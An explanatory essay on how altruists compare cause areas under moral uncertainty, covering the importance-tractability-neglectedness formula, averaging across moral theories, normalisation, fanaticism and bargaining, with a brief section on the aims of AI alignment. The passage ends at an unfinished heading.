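# Moral uncertainty and the division of altruistic effort between causes, including AI alignment

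## How altruists compare causes, and three kinds of ignorance

People who give money or working time to help others must choose between broad problems, called cause areas, such as malaria, the treatment of farm animals, pandemics and the safety of artificial intelligence. Comparing whole cause areas, rather than, say, two malaria charities, is a central concern of effective altruism, a movement of donors, researchers and professionals who try to do as much good as they can. The comparison would be hard even if everyone agreed about right and wrong. Donors are also unsure which moral theory is correct, and some philosophers argue that every society, including present ones, overlooks something that matters a great deal.

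### Expected value and the formula for comparing causes

Donors rarely know exactly what a donation will achieve. The standard way to choose under uncertainty is to take the option with the highest expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* works through a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If the cure is worth +100, the relief +90 and the death −100, drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and drug A has 90. Jill should prescribe A, even though she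 knows that one of the other two drugs would be better.

The same arithmetic carries over to causes. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the work of a charity that gives career advice, scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a sure 10% reduction in it (while admitting that someone averse to risk might not value the two equally). The difficulty is that almost nobody can estimate directly how much good an extra dollar does against, say, the risk of pandemics. So the framework breaks the estimate into parts. Holden Karnofsky developed the first version around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, a grant-making project that later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the parts definitions that multiply together, which the EA Forum's *ITN framework* sets out. They are importance, tractability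 and neglectedness:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first ratio is importance, the second is tractability and the third is neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per dollar.

Neglectedness is the easiest factor to illustrate with numbers. A $10 million grant doubles the budget of a field that now spends $10 million a year, but adds only 1% to the budget of a field that spends $1 billion. Suppose that doubling either field's budget would solve 5% of its problem, and that each percent solved is worth 10 units of good. The grant then does 50 units of good in the small field and about 0.7 in the large one. The ratio is about 70 rather than 100 because returns diminish, so the last dollars of a grant that doubles a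 field's budget achieve less than the first. For the donor to be indifferent, solving one percent of the larger field's problem would have to be worth about 70 times as much as solving one percent of the smaller field's.

This assumes that each doubling of resources solves a similar share of the problem, so that returns are logarithmic. People take the best opportunities first, so later money buys less. There is some evidence for this in global health. Estimates collected in 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* suggest that wider vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in the 2000s, in 2025 prices, while the cheapest life-saving programmes today cost around $3,000 per life. But the assumption is only a default for when we know little about a problem's structure. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*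 gives the example of a heap of rubbish in a backyard, where each dollar spent on hauling it away removes about as much as the last. A commenter on the same essay gives the example of the COVID vaccine, where going from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, since neither sum could supply billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion could make a real difference.

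A low budget is also an ambiguous signal. 80,000 Hours counts neglect in a cause's favour only if others neglect it for bad reasons, such as not valuing the people or animals who would benefit. Neglect can also have good reasons. Another commenter on the tractability essay looked into adaptation to extreme heat and found no organisation working on it, so there was nowhere to send money.

A cause's score also depends on how broadly the cause is defined. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole simply because it is one of the more promising parts of global health, so anyone can raise a cause's score by defining it narrowly. The scores from 80,000 Hours imply that some problems are 10,000 times more effective to work on than others. The organization does not believe the differences are that large, partly because the scoring probably contains mistakes and partly because the future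 is unpredictable enough for work on unpromising problems to turn out useful. Where someone has measured the effect of a dollar directly, as health economists often have, the three ratios are unnecessary.

### Facts, known theories and unconceived concerns

The first ratio in the formula contains a moral judgement. To compare health with extinction, 80,000 Hours uses a conversion table in which cutting the risk of human extinction by 1% is worth as much as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. It acknowledges that such exchange rates depend heavily on one's worldview and values. A donor who gives no weight to people not yet born would choose a very different rate without making any arithmetic error.

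A donor can therefore go wrong in ways that call for different remedies. The most familiar is ignorance of fact. Someone who wanted fewer teenagers to commit crimes might have funded Scared Straight, an American programme that took young offenders to see life in jail. Participants committed fewer crimes afterwards, which made the programme seem to work, but crime fell by more among similar teenagers who never took part. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy estimated that each dollar spent caused over $200 of social harm. The donor's values were fine, and a comparison group would have corrected the mistake.

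Other choices stay hard even when the relevant facts are known. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Even if she knows everything relevant about what the money would do, she may not know whether she is obliged to give it, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. This is moral uncertainty. Alice can hold a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each moral theory she takes seriously. She can also use each theory to judge how choiceworthy an act is, meaning how strong the reasons for it are according to that theory, but she lacks a way to combine these judgments.

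Most choices between causes have this structure. Davis, in *We Should be Uncertain about Cause Prioritization in Philanthropy*, contrasts them with choices within a cause. Nearly all moral theories agree that saving 100 lives is better than saving 10, and that if two charities distribute nets, the one that saves more lives with the same money is preferable. But choosing between malaria nets and campaigns for better treatment of hens depends on how a hen's welfare compares with a child's. A trial can measure how many hens leave cages, but not how much each of them matters. Davis thinks that thought experiments, which are most of the evidence on such questions, should rarely leave anyone even 75% confident. One can dispute the figure, but he seems right that the formula is well founded for comparisons within a cause and contested for comparisons between causes.

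Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call the third kind of ignorance limited awareness. People with limited awareness fail to take account of a possibility because they lack the concept, have never thought of it, or have forgotten it for the moment. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, importing coal was a realistic alternative, but the country's leaders did not consider coal's effect on the climate. On this view, they chose well while unaware of one of the best reasons for their choice.

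Steele and Stefánsson take people's ends as given, so their cases concern unnoticed facts. The moral counterpart is a concern that is missing from present moral thinking but would change what a donor ought to fund. Suppose a merchant in 1700 is dividing a bequest between a hospital and a school. If it has never occurred to him that animal suffering could have a claim on his estate, he has no credence in that claim, not even a low one, and it will not affect his decision however carefully he weighs the hospital against the school. He differs from Alice, who can name the theories she is torn between, and from someone with thin or conflicting evidence, who at least knows what the evidence is about.

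Some unawareness of this kind is harder to overcome than the merchant's. A friend could have explained the idea of animal suffering to him in an afternoon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a more extreme example from Robert Nozick, in which neolithic people try to anticipate their effects on the twenty-first century. They arguably could not even have framed the right questions. Argument and wider reading might fairly soon turn up the concerns missing today if they are like the merchant's, but if they are like the neolithic ones, people may need concepts that nobody can yet supply. Steele and Stefánsson hold that people can predict that their awareness will grow, though not what they will become aware of. A donor may therefore reasonably believe that an important concern is missing from the list without being able to name it.

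The three kinds of ignorance affect the formula differently. Factual mistakes can distort any of the ratios. Moral uncertainty mainly affects importance, which is the good done by solving a given share of a problem. The formula omits undiscovered moral concerns, since nobody proposes those problems for scoring.

### Two meanings of neglect

In the formula, a neglected cause is one that gets little money and few workers now. According to 80,000 Hours figures from 2019 or earlier, the world spent about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming, so factory farming was over a thousand times more neglected. People also call a moral idea neglected when humanity failed for centuries to have it or take it seriously. Neglect in this historical sense doesn't show that a cause is short of money now or that an extra dollar would go far.

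A cause that is newly recognised, or that nobody has thought of yet, is not necessarily neglected. Funding can grow quickly once an idea catches on. Scientists discovered in the nineteenth century that human activity could warm the climate, and the danger became widely known only in the 1970s, yet governments and companies now spend large sums on climate change. People can also work on a problem without intending to, so even a concern that nobody has conceived could be getting some help. For example, few researchers set out to prevent the causes of ageing, but 80,000 Hours thinks that most progress on ageing probably comes from biomedical research with other aims.

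An old idea can also have received little study. Catholic theologians were debating what to do under moral uncertainty by 1577, but as of 2020, MacAskill and colleagues counted one book and fewer than twenty articles in modern times that treated it at length.

Lack of moral recognition and lack of funding are connected, though more loosely. Causes often lack money because most people do not value those who would benefit, and 80,000 Hours names animals and future generations as the most likely to be neglected for this reason. A newly recognised concern with few adherents may well be underfunded for a while, but a donor has to check how much is being spent on it. Before anyone has conceived of a concern, nobody spends money directly on it or can choose to. A donor at that stage can fund only the search for it or some general preparation, so the relevant figure is what others already spend on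 those activities.

### What AI alignment aims at

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims they are meant to pursue. People work on it partly because a very capable system with the wrong aims could do enormous and perhaps irreversible damage. People disagree about which aims are right, and they use the word "alignment" for at least three different targets.

The most modest target is the user's intent, where the system does what the user wants within limits on harmful requests. A second target is the values people hold now, which differ between people and cultures and may conflict with what a particular user wants. The most ambitious is the values people would hold after better information and long reflection. Suppose an egg producer asks a system for the cheapest legal way to house a million hens. A system aligned with intent designs the cages. One aligned with present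 values might also design them in a society that accepts caged hens, but it would refuse to help the producer deceive inspectors. One aligned with reflective values would object to the cages if people would condemn them after reflection. Building that system would require a way to find out what people would conclude.

Commercial work leans towards the modest end. Customers pay for systems that carry out tasks, and a developer can ask people whether an answer did what the user wanted. No comparable test exists for what humanity would think after reflection. The choice of target matters a lot to a donor worried about missing moral concerns, because a system that faithfully follows its user can also carry out the user's moral mistakes.

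Such a donor faces three questions. The first is how to choose between causes when the known moral theories disagree about them. The second is whether any method of choosing can allow for concerns nobody has thought of, and whether a donor who used it would fund research into ethics, save, keep options open, or do something else. The third is whether, given the answers, the donor should fund AI alignment over the other uses of the money.

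## Averaging over moral theories, and the rules that compete with it

The best-developed answer to the donor's first question carries expected value over to moral theories, with credences in place of probabilities and choiceworthiness in place of the value of outcomes:

expected choiceworthiness of an option = sum, over all the theories, of (credence in the theory × choiceworthiness of the option under that theory)

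The result is an average weighted by credence, and the donor chooses the option with the highest average. Philosophers call this rule maximising expected choiceworthiness. According to MacAskill and colleagues, whose book defends the rule, Ted Lockhart seems to have opened the modern discussion of moral uncertainty with a 1977 article. People often treated averaging as the default with little argument, so MacAskill and Ord wrote *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?* (2020) to supply the arguments.

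### Three theories and three causes

Suppose a donor is choosing between health programmes for poor people, campaigns for better treatment of hens, and work to reduce the risk of human extinction. Her credence is 0.5 that only people alive now count, 0.3 that animals count too, and 0.2 that future people count as well. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Only people alive now count (0.5) | Animals count too (0.3) | Future people count as well (0.2) | Average |
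|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hen welfare | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Extinction risk | 2 | 2 | 500 | 101.6 |

The average for extinction risk is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 500 = 101.6, five times the average for hen welfare, so under this rule she should fund work on extinction risk. But 100 of the 101.6 comes from a theory she thinks is probably false. Under the other two theories, which together have 0.8 of her credence, the same work scores 2, well below health. If she acted only on the theory she finds most likely, she would fund health.

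Whether this result is reasonable depends on whether the 500 is on the same scale as the 10s and 40s. If the donor has good reason to think that preventing extinction would matter 50 times as much as the health programmes on the view that future people count, then a one-in-five chance that this view is right is a serious consideration. But if the 500 is on a separate scale, adding it to the other numbers is meaningless. Much of the dispute about averaging is over whether different moral theories' values can be put on a common scale.

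### Treating moral doubt like factual doubt

MacAskill and colleagues defend averaging by analogy with other kinds of uncertainty. People are unsure about many kinds of claims, whether biological or not, necessary or contingent, and nobody thinks the right decision rule depends on the kind. Drawing on an argument by the philosopher Andrew Sepielli, MacAskill and colleagues say it would be arbitrary to make an exception for moral claims.

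Someone who doesn't know whether a moral theory is true can assign it a probability, even though the theory, unlike a coin toss, has no chance of coming out either way. The probability measures what the person knows. The same holds in mathematics. The thousandth decimal digit of π either is a 7 or is not, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is.

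The case of Sophie is a more persuasive argument for applying the same rule to factual and moral doubt. Sophie is sure that she should not eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether she doubts what chickens experience or which experiences make a creature a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to put a lot of resources into finding out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken. Donors are often in her position. Someone unsure about donating to help hens may doubt how much hens suffer, how much such suffering matters, or both.

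Averaging can also recommend an option that is not best under any theory, and sometimes this seems right. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. She can give it all to the woman, who will survive with welfare 50, give it all to the chimpanzee, who will recover completely with welfare 100, or split it so that each survives with welfare 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. If it counts for nothing, treating the woman scores 50, splitting scores 49 and treating the chimpanzee scores 0. If it counts fully, the scores are 50, 98 and 100. The averages are 50, 73.5 and 50, so she should split the drug. Either of the other choices would risk a grave wrong for a gain of at most 2.

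The analogy has limits. It implies that a donor should treat moral doubt as she should treat factual doubt, so if some aversion to risk is right under factual doubt, it is right under moral doubt too. It also supports averaging only where the scores under different theories share a scale.

### The objection that moral ignorance changes nothing

Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman reject both averaging and its rivals. They think that what a person ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, not on how sure she is of it. In *Running Risks Morally* (2014), Weatherson argues that good people care about things like helping the needy and keeping promises. Someone who hedges between theories seems to care instead about doing whatever is labelled "right", which he regards as a kind of fetish. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015), Harman argues that someone who believes a wrong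 act is required already cares too little about what makes it wrong, so her ignorance doesn't excuse her.

MacAskill and colleagues answer the charge of fetishism by arguing that a decent person can care about both the needy and acting rightly, and would be worse for lacking either concern. They also point out that Weatherson allows people to avoid an act because it might be cowardice or free riding. That concession seems to cover most donors, since someone who funds hen campaigns because the suffering of hens might matter is moved by the suffering.

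They reply to Harman that Susan has done all anyone could ask. She has weighed the evidence and the arguments, still cannot tell which act is right, and avoids the one that might be terrible. She is unlike a fanatic who commits atrocities, certain that they are right, without ever having tried to find out whether they are.

Susan's case also suggests that "ought" has two senses. She knows that splitting the drug is slightly wrong whichever theory is true, yet she plainly ought to split it. If "ought" had only one sense, her conclusion would contradict both theories, and she would have to revise her credences, which she has no reason to do.

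Weatherson also raises a regress objection. If people need a rule for handling doubts about morality, they may need another for doubts about that rule, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues reply that nobody can be uncertain at infinitely many levels, so the regress stops somewhere. That is true, but a donor may well be torn between averaging and its rivals, and the reply gives her no way to handle that doubt.

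On the view that only the true moral theory matters, a donor should fund whatever that theory recommends, but she can't do this without knowing which theory is true. The view is still a useful reminder that hedging sensibly does not make a choice right. If hens matter as much as humans, a donor who ignores them can still choose wrongly, however carefully she weighs the theories.

Another objection is that averaging is too demanding. Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries must give away a large part of their income, and almost anyone should have some credence that he is right. Since everyone agrees that giving is at least permissible, even a tiny credence in his view seems enough to favour giving. MacAskill and colleagues respond that the demandingness of Singer's view is a reason for lower credence in it, and that also using it to reject averaging would count it twice. They add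 that most people should have some credence that spending the money on themselves or their families is the better choice all things considered, so giving also carries moral risk.

### Putting theories on one scale

A moral theory can specify the relative sizes of the gaps between options without specifying their absolute sizes. Multiplying all its scores by a hundred leaves its recommendations unchanged but changes the average across theories. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021), a study of software agents that act on several theories at once, gives the example of one theory that uses "utils" and another that uses "micro-utils". The theory with the smaller unit gets larger numbers, and so far too much weight.

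The donor's choice is just as sensitive. Dividing all the scores in her future-people column by 100 gives health, hen welfare and extinction risk 0.1, 0.4 and 5. This changes neither that theory's ranking nor the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, but the averages become about 8, 12 and 2.6, so hen welfare ranks first.

Finding something on which two theories agree does not always fix the scale between them. Utilitarians add up welfare, while prioritarians give extra weight to people who have had less of it. Both hold that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, so one might set the value of saving the second person equal on both theories. MacAskill and colleagues try this with Annie and Betty, who will each live nine more years if they get a drug, and suppose that the prioritarian takes the square root of years lived. If both have lived 16 years, saving the second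 person is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian. If both have lived 64 years, it is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian and still 9 to the utilitarian. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and nearly 17 in the second, so the scale depends on how long the people in the chosen example have already lived.

Some philosophers conclude that moral theories have no common unit of value. If so, a natural fallback is to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, however large the values it assigns. Lockhart proposed treating the best option under every theory as equally good and the worst as equally bad. Sepielli objected that this was arbitrary, because one could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the average one.

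MacAskill and colleagues favour equalising the variance, a measure of how widely the scores under a theory are spread. They argue that only this gives theories an equal say. To apply it, subtract the theory's mean score from each score and divide by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance:

normalised score = (score − mean score under the theory) ÷ standard deviation of scores under the theory

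If only people alive now count, the scores are 10, 0 and 2, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 4.3. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1.39, −0.93 and −0.46. If future people count as well, the scores are 10, 40 and 500, which become −0.77, −0.64 and 1.41. Averaging the normalised scores by credence gives health about 0.41, hen welfare −0.18 and extinction risk −0.23, so health wins. The result would be much the same if the 500 were 500 million, because with three options no normalised score can exceed the square root of 2, or about 1.41.

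Some theories only rank options, without defining how large the gaps between them are. Kant's ethics plausibly ranks murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but it seems meaningless to ask whether the first gap is larger than the second. For such theories, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule, which comes from the study of elections. Under each theory, an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The donor multiplies each score by her credence in that theory, then adds up the results for each option.

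They illustrate it with a judge, Julia, who can convict a man she believes innocent and so appease a mob, order a retrial, or acquit him and set off a deadly riot. She has credence 0.35 in a theory that ranks conviction first, retrial second and acquittal last, 0.34 in one that ranks retrial first, acquittal second and conviction last, and 0.31 in one that ranks acquittal first, retrial second and conviction last. If she acts on the most likely theory, she convicts the man, even though the other two theories, which together have 0.65 of her credence, rank conviction last. The Borda rule gives conviction −0.6, acquittal −0.08 and retrial 0.68, so it selects retrial. All three theories rank retrial first or second, and it seems the sensible verdict.

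The authors prefer this rule to ones that always choose an option if it beats every other in head-to-head comparison, because under any such rule, becoming more confident in a theory can lead to a choice that is worse by that theory's standards.

Applied to the donor's example, the rules give:

| Rule | Health | Hen welfare | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10 | 20 | 101.6 |
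| Equal range (Lockhart) | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Equal variance | 0.41 | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| Borda rule | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The rules that discard the original units all choose health, mainly because health is best under the theory with half her credence.

These rules share an awkward feature, in that the answer can depend on options nobody would choose. Suppose the list also includes a harmful programme that scores −100 under all three theories. The donor would never fund it, but with variance equalised over the longer list, extinction risk scores 0.68, hen welfare 0.48 and health 0.39. The harmful programme widens the spread of scores under the most likely theory so much that, once variance is equalised, that theory's gap between health and the other two causes becomes trivial. Adding the programme doesn't change the Borda rule's answer, but adding similar options can. If three slightly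 different hen campaigns replace the single one, and all the theories rank those three in the same order, the best of them scores 1.6 against 0.6 for health.

No voting rule removes the problem entirely. Ecoffet and Lehman apply Kenneth Arrow's theorem to moral theories, treating each theory as a voter. Under the theorem, if a voting rule doesn't use chance, respects unanimous preferences, and never lets an added option change the choice among the old ones, then one voter decides everything. MacAskill and colleagues accept that under their own account, a person's choices from different lists of options may not form a consistent ranking.

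For the donor in the example, normalising looks like a mistake anyway. Her three theories assign the same value to health and differ only over who else counts. That gives her a common unit, much as Susan has when she compares a woman's welfare with a chimpanzee's. Normalising discards that unit and treats a theory on which vastly more is at stake as if no more were at stake than on the others. Someone might argue that counting animals and future people means spreading a fixed amount of concern more thinly, in which case health would no longer score 10 on every theory. But the donor would need a reason to read her theories that way. Normalising makes more sense when she is torn between, say, a theory of rights and a theory of total welfare.

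### Acting on the likeliest theory

My Favourite Theory is the rule of following whichever moral theory one finds most likely. It requires no common scale across theories, and adding a programme to the list cannot change which theory one follows. In effect, that theory becomes the dictator in Arrow's theorem, the single voter whose preferences determine the group's ranking. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the rule in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014).

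Gustafsson and Torpman can repair flaws in the crude form of the rule. If a person's favourite theory permits two acts and the next most likely theory forbids one of them, the crude rule allows either, although only one carries a moral risk. Gustafsson and Torpman let the next most likely theory break such ties, and then the one after that. When two theories tie for first place, their version forbids acting on the one the person has violated more recently. This prevents someone from sabotaging an abortion clinic on Wednesday under one theory and punishing himself for it on Thursday under the other.

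The problem of how to count theories is harder to solve. Suppose the donor notices that "only people alive now count" covers two views, one of which gives a little extra weight to the worst-off, and that she has credence 0.25 in each. Both views favour health. But her favourite theory is now the one on which animals count too, at 0.3, so she must switch from health to hens even though she has learned nothing new about hens.

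Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two views are versions of one theory if a person is certain she will never face a situation where they disagree, but few people could be certain of that. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Tracy, who is almost sure that some form of prioritarianism is true but doesn't know how much extra weight the worse-off should get. She gives 1% credence to each of 98 forms, which differ only in rare cases, and 2% to utilitarianism. Utilitarianism is the single theory she finds most likely, so under the rule she must follow it even when all 98 forms condemn what it recommends.

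Susan could instead pick the option most likely to be right, which does not depend on how she counts theories but still leaves out how much is at stake. She could never split the drug under either rule, since no theory she considers possible ranks splitting as best. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* adds that uncertainty has no real effect on decisions under My Favourite Theory. A donor who slightly prefers one theory to its rivals acts exactly like one who is certain of it.

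In later unpublished work, Gustafsson has suggested grouping theories that share a scale, choosing the group with the most total credence, and averaging within it. Tracy's problem remains if none of her theories share a scale. The theories of the donor with three causes plausibly do share one. If so, they form a single group, and the repaired rule gives the same answer as averaging.

### When a small credence decides the matter

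Averaging has a more serious problem than its dependence on scales, which is that a theory the donor thinks is almost certainly false can determine where all her money goes. Suppose her credences change to 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, so that she nearly dismisses the claims of future people. Health still averages 10, hen welfare now averages 16 and extinction risk about 7, so she funds the hen campaigns. Then she reads a higher estimate of how many people might live in the future, and raises the value of extinction risk work under the third theory from 500 to 5,000. Its average rises to about 52, so she moves all her giving to it. Any value above about 1,400 would have had the same effect.

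Philosophers call this fanaticism. It can arise even without a large future. Rethink Priorities gives the example of someone with a tiny credence that cutting down a tree is as wrong as killing many people. That person would have to protect every forest, even if doing so greatly harmed humans.

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, formally define fanaticism and prove that averaging is fanatical in the most extreme sense they define. In their example, a firefighting robot can save a person it sees collapsed in one room or break into another where there is a 50% chance that four residents are trapped. Under a utilitarian theory with credence 0.99, the first choice scores −2 and the second −1. Under a duty-based theory with credence 0.01, they score −1,000 and −10,000. The credence-weighted averages are −11.98 and −100.99, so the robot saves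 the person it can see, even though the theory to which it gives 99% credence favours the other room.

Someone who accepts the analogy with factual doubt can accept that an unlikely moral theory should guide their choices when its stakes are high enough. An engineer who thought a dam had a 1% chance of collapsing onto a town would not call it fanatical to spend money on the dam. If the stakes under the unlikely theory really are that high, it is hard to see why a 1% chance should count for less because the doubt is moral. This seems right at 1%, but it is much less comforting at one in a billion, where expected value gives strange advice even about factual questions, so treating moral doubt the same way leads to strange advice too.

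MacAskill and colleagues say their account solves the problem because it averages raw scores only where theories share a scale and normalises where they do not. That helps with the tree, since a theory that counts felling it as murder may share no unit with the others. Equalising variance would limit a theory with credence 0.01 to a contribution of about 0.014 in a choice between three options. But the account helps the donor less. If her theories agree about health, she has no independent reason to normalise, and doing so only because she dislikes the answer would be cheating.

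One can also keep the common scale and replace the average. Szabo and colleagues propose dropping the most extreme scores before averaging, which reduces fanaticism, or taking the median, which removes it. Suppose the donor discards the top and bottom 5% of her credence for each cause. With credences of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, the hen campaigns win with a score of about 15.6, whether the third theory's score for extinction risk is 500 or 5,000. With the original 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, extinction risk still wins easily, with a score of 85. Many people would want those answers, but the 5% is arbitrary, and a theory just below the cut-off would have no effect even if it implied an enormous wrong. The median ignores far more. With credences of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, it chooses health and so disregards a 40% credence that animals count. Bargaining between theories and splitting the money in proportion to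 credence are other ways to limit the influence of a small credence.

The problem also arises beyond invented scores, in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (2017), Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord found that as the number of lives at stake grows, averaging pushes someone who is unsure which theory of population is true towards the choice favoured by the total view and the critical-level view, even if she has low credence in both. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare. The critical-level view is a close relative that counts only welfare above some threshold.

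In a made-up example, ten billion people have welfare 10 each, and someone can add more people with welfare 5 each. On the total view, every extra billion people adds 5 billion units of welfare. On the average view, which ranks outcomes by welfare per person, adding them makes things worse, but the average stays above 5. If the scales are set so that raising everyone's welfare by one unit today is worth the same on both views, the loss on the average view never exceeds 50 billion units, while the gain on the total view has no limit. With 99% credence in the average view and 1% in the total view, averaging across the two views counts against adding fewer than 980 billion people and in favour of adding more.

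The same reasoning can favour a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller, flourishing one, even for someone who finds that conclusion almost impossible to believe. One could take this as evidence against averaging or as a surprising discovery about what uncertain people should do. Anyone who takes it as evidence against averaging has to explain which of its steps fails. Limiting the influence of large numbers means setting cut-offs and discarding units, as the other rules do.

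For a donor who does average, this also affects which estimates most need careful thought. If she halves her credence in the theory that counts future people, from 0.2 to 0.1, and divides the rest between the other two theories in proportion to their existing credences, extinction risk still beats hen welfare by about 52 to 17.5. If she keeps the credence at 0.2 but cuts the value of extinction risk work under that theory from 500 to 50, extinction risk falls to 11.6 and hen welfare wins with 20.

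## Splitting resources between moral theories

Averaging across moral theories usually sends a donor's whole budget to one cause. If returns are linear, the cause with the highest average value for the first dollar also has it for the last. Yet many donors torn between moral theories feel they ought to divide the money. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) set out to defend that feeling. The simplest version, which they call Proportionality, is that someone with x% credence in a moral theory should use x% of her resources in the way that theory recommends.

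### Where proportional splitting works and where it fails

Their leading case, Torn Up, concerns Jane, who is giving away her fortune. One of her two theories implies that she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, and the other that she should support local soup kitchens. Suppose she has 60% credence in the first and 40% in the second, and that each theory makes its own charity five times as choiceworthy per dollar as the other. If d% of the fortune goes to deworming, the average score is 260 + 0.8d, so under averaging she should give everything to deworming, for a score of 340. A 60/40 split scores 308, a fairly small loss, and splitting makes her giving somewhat more stable. A slip in her credence from 51% to 49% would move the entire fortune under averaging, but only 2% of it under Proportionality.

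Proportionality is easy to apply in Torn Up because money can be divided and the two charities do not interfere with each other. In Trolley, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless you push George, who is wearing a heavy backpack, into its path. You have 10% credence in a theory on which you should push him and 90% in one that forbids it. Proportionality gives no answer here because pushing George, unlike money, cannot be divided.

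In Mining Safari, splitting is possible but disastrous. Floodwater threatens 10 giraffes in shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B. You have enough bricks to block one shaft, which saves the animals in it and drowns the others. If you partly block both, the debris kills everything. If you leave both alone, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. You are equally torn between Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which (we may suppose) it counts a quarter as much. Kaczmarek and colleagues score the options as follows:

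| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Someone who gave half the bricks to each theory would end up in the bottom row, which both theories rank last. (The third row looks like a slip, since six giraffes and twelve canaries come to 18 and 9. The failure of Proportionality is the same either way, but the comparison with averaging is not. On the printed figures averaging favours blocking shaft B, by 12.5 to 12, and on the corrected ones it favours blocking neither, with 13.5.)

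Splitting money between charities can cause the same waste. Jane is now equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating people gravely wrongs them. The best option is a fertility charity on the first theory and a contraception charity on the second. Malaria nets are a decent second best on both. If Jane splits her savings between the fertility and contraception charities, the extra births and the prevented births cancel out, and her money does no good on either theory. Spending it all on nets would be better according to both.

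Two real donors in this position could make a deal, which Toby Ord called moral trade in a 2015 paper of that name. For example, a supporter of gun rights and a supporter of gun control might both give to Oxfam instead of funding opposing campaigns that cancel out. The proposal is that one person who is uncertain between two moral theories should divide their resources as two such donors would agree to.

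### How the bargain works

Imagine that each theory has a representative who cares only about how well things go by that theory's standards. We first need a disagreement point, which is what each representative gets if they fail to agree. No representative will accept less than that, so any option that leaves one of them below it drops out. For each remaining option, work out how much every representative gains over the disagreement point, and then multiply the gains, weighting each by credence:

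weighted Nash product of an option = product, over all the theories, of (choiceworthiness of the option − choiceworthiness of the disagreement point) ^ credence

The agreed option is the one with the highest product. The formula comes from the mathematician John Nash, who in 1950 studied bargaining between people of equal standing and so used no weights. He proved that choosing the option with the highest product of gains is the only method that meets four conditions. The method must choose an option that can't be improved for one bargainer without hurting another, treat bargainers in identical positions alike, give the same answer if unchosen options are removed, and give the same answer whatever units each bargainer uses.

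The last condition makes this method attractive for handling moral uncertainty. Multiplying one theory's scores by a hundred multiplies every option's product by the same constant, so the ranking doesn't change and the donor doesn't need to put the theories on a common scale. Multiplication also favours even gains. If one deal gives two equally weighted representatives 4 each and another gives them 2 and 6, the totals are equal but the unweighted products are 16 and 12.

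For Procreation, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest scores of 10 for spending everything on a theory's favoured charity, −10 for spending it all on the opposite one, and 3 for nets. Splitting the money between fertility and contraception gives both representatives 0, while nets give them 3 each, so they agree on nets. Averaging also favours nets at equal credences. If Jane's credence in total utilitarianism rises to 70%, fertility averages 4 against 3 for nets, so averaging puts all the money into fertility. But suppose the representatives bargain from a 70/30 split, which scores 4 for the utilitarian and −4 for the anti-natalist. Maximising the weighted product then puts about 42% into fertility and 58% into nets. Both representatives do better than under the 70/30 split, scoring roughly 5.9 and −2.5.

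### Three versions of the approach

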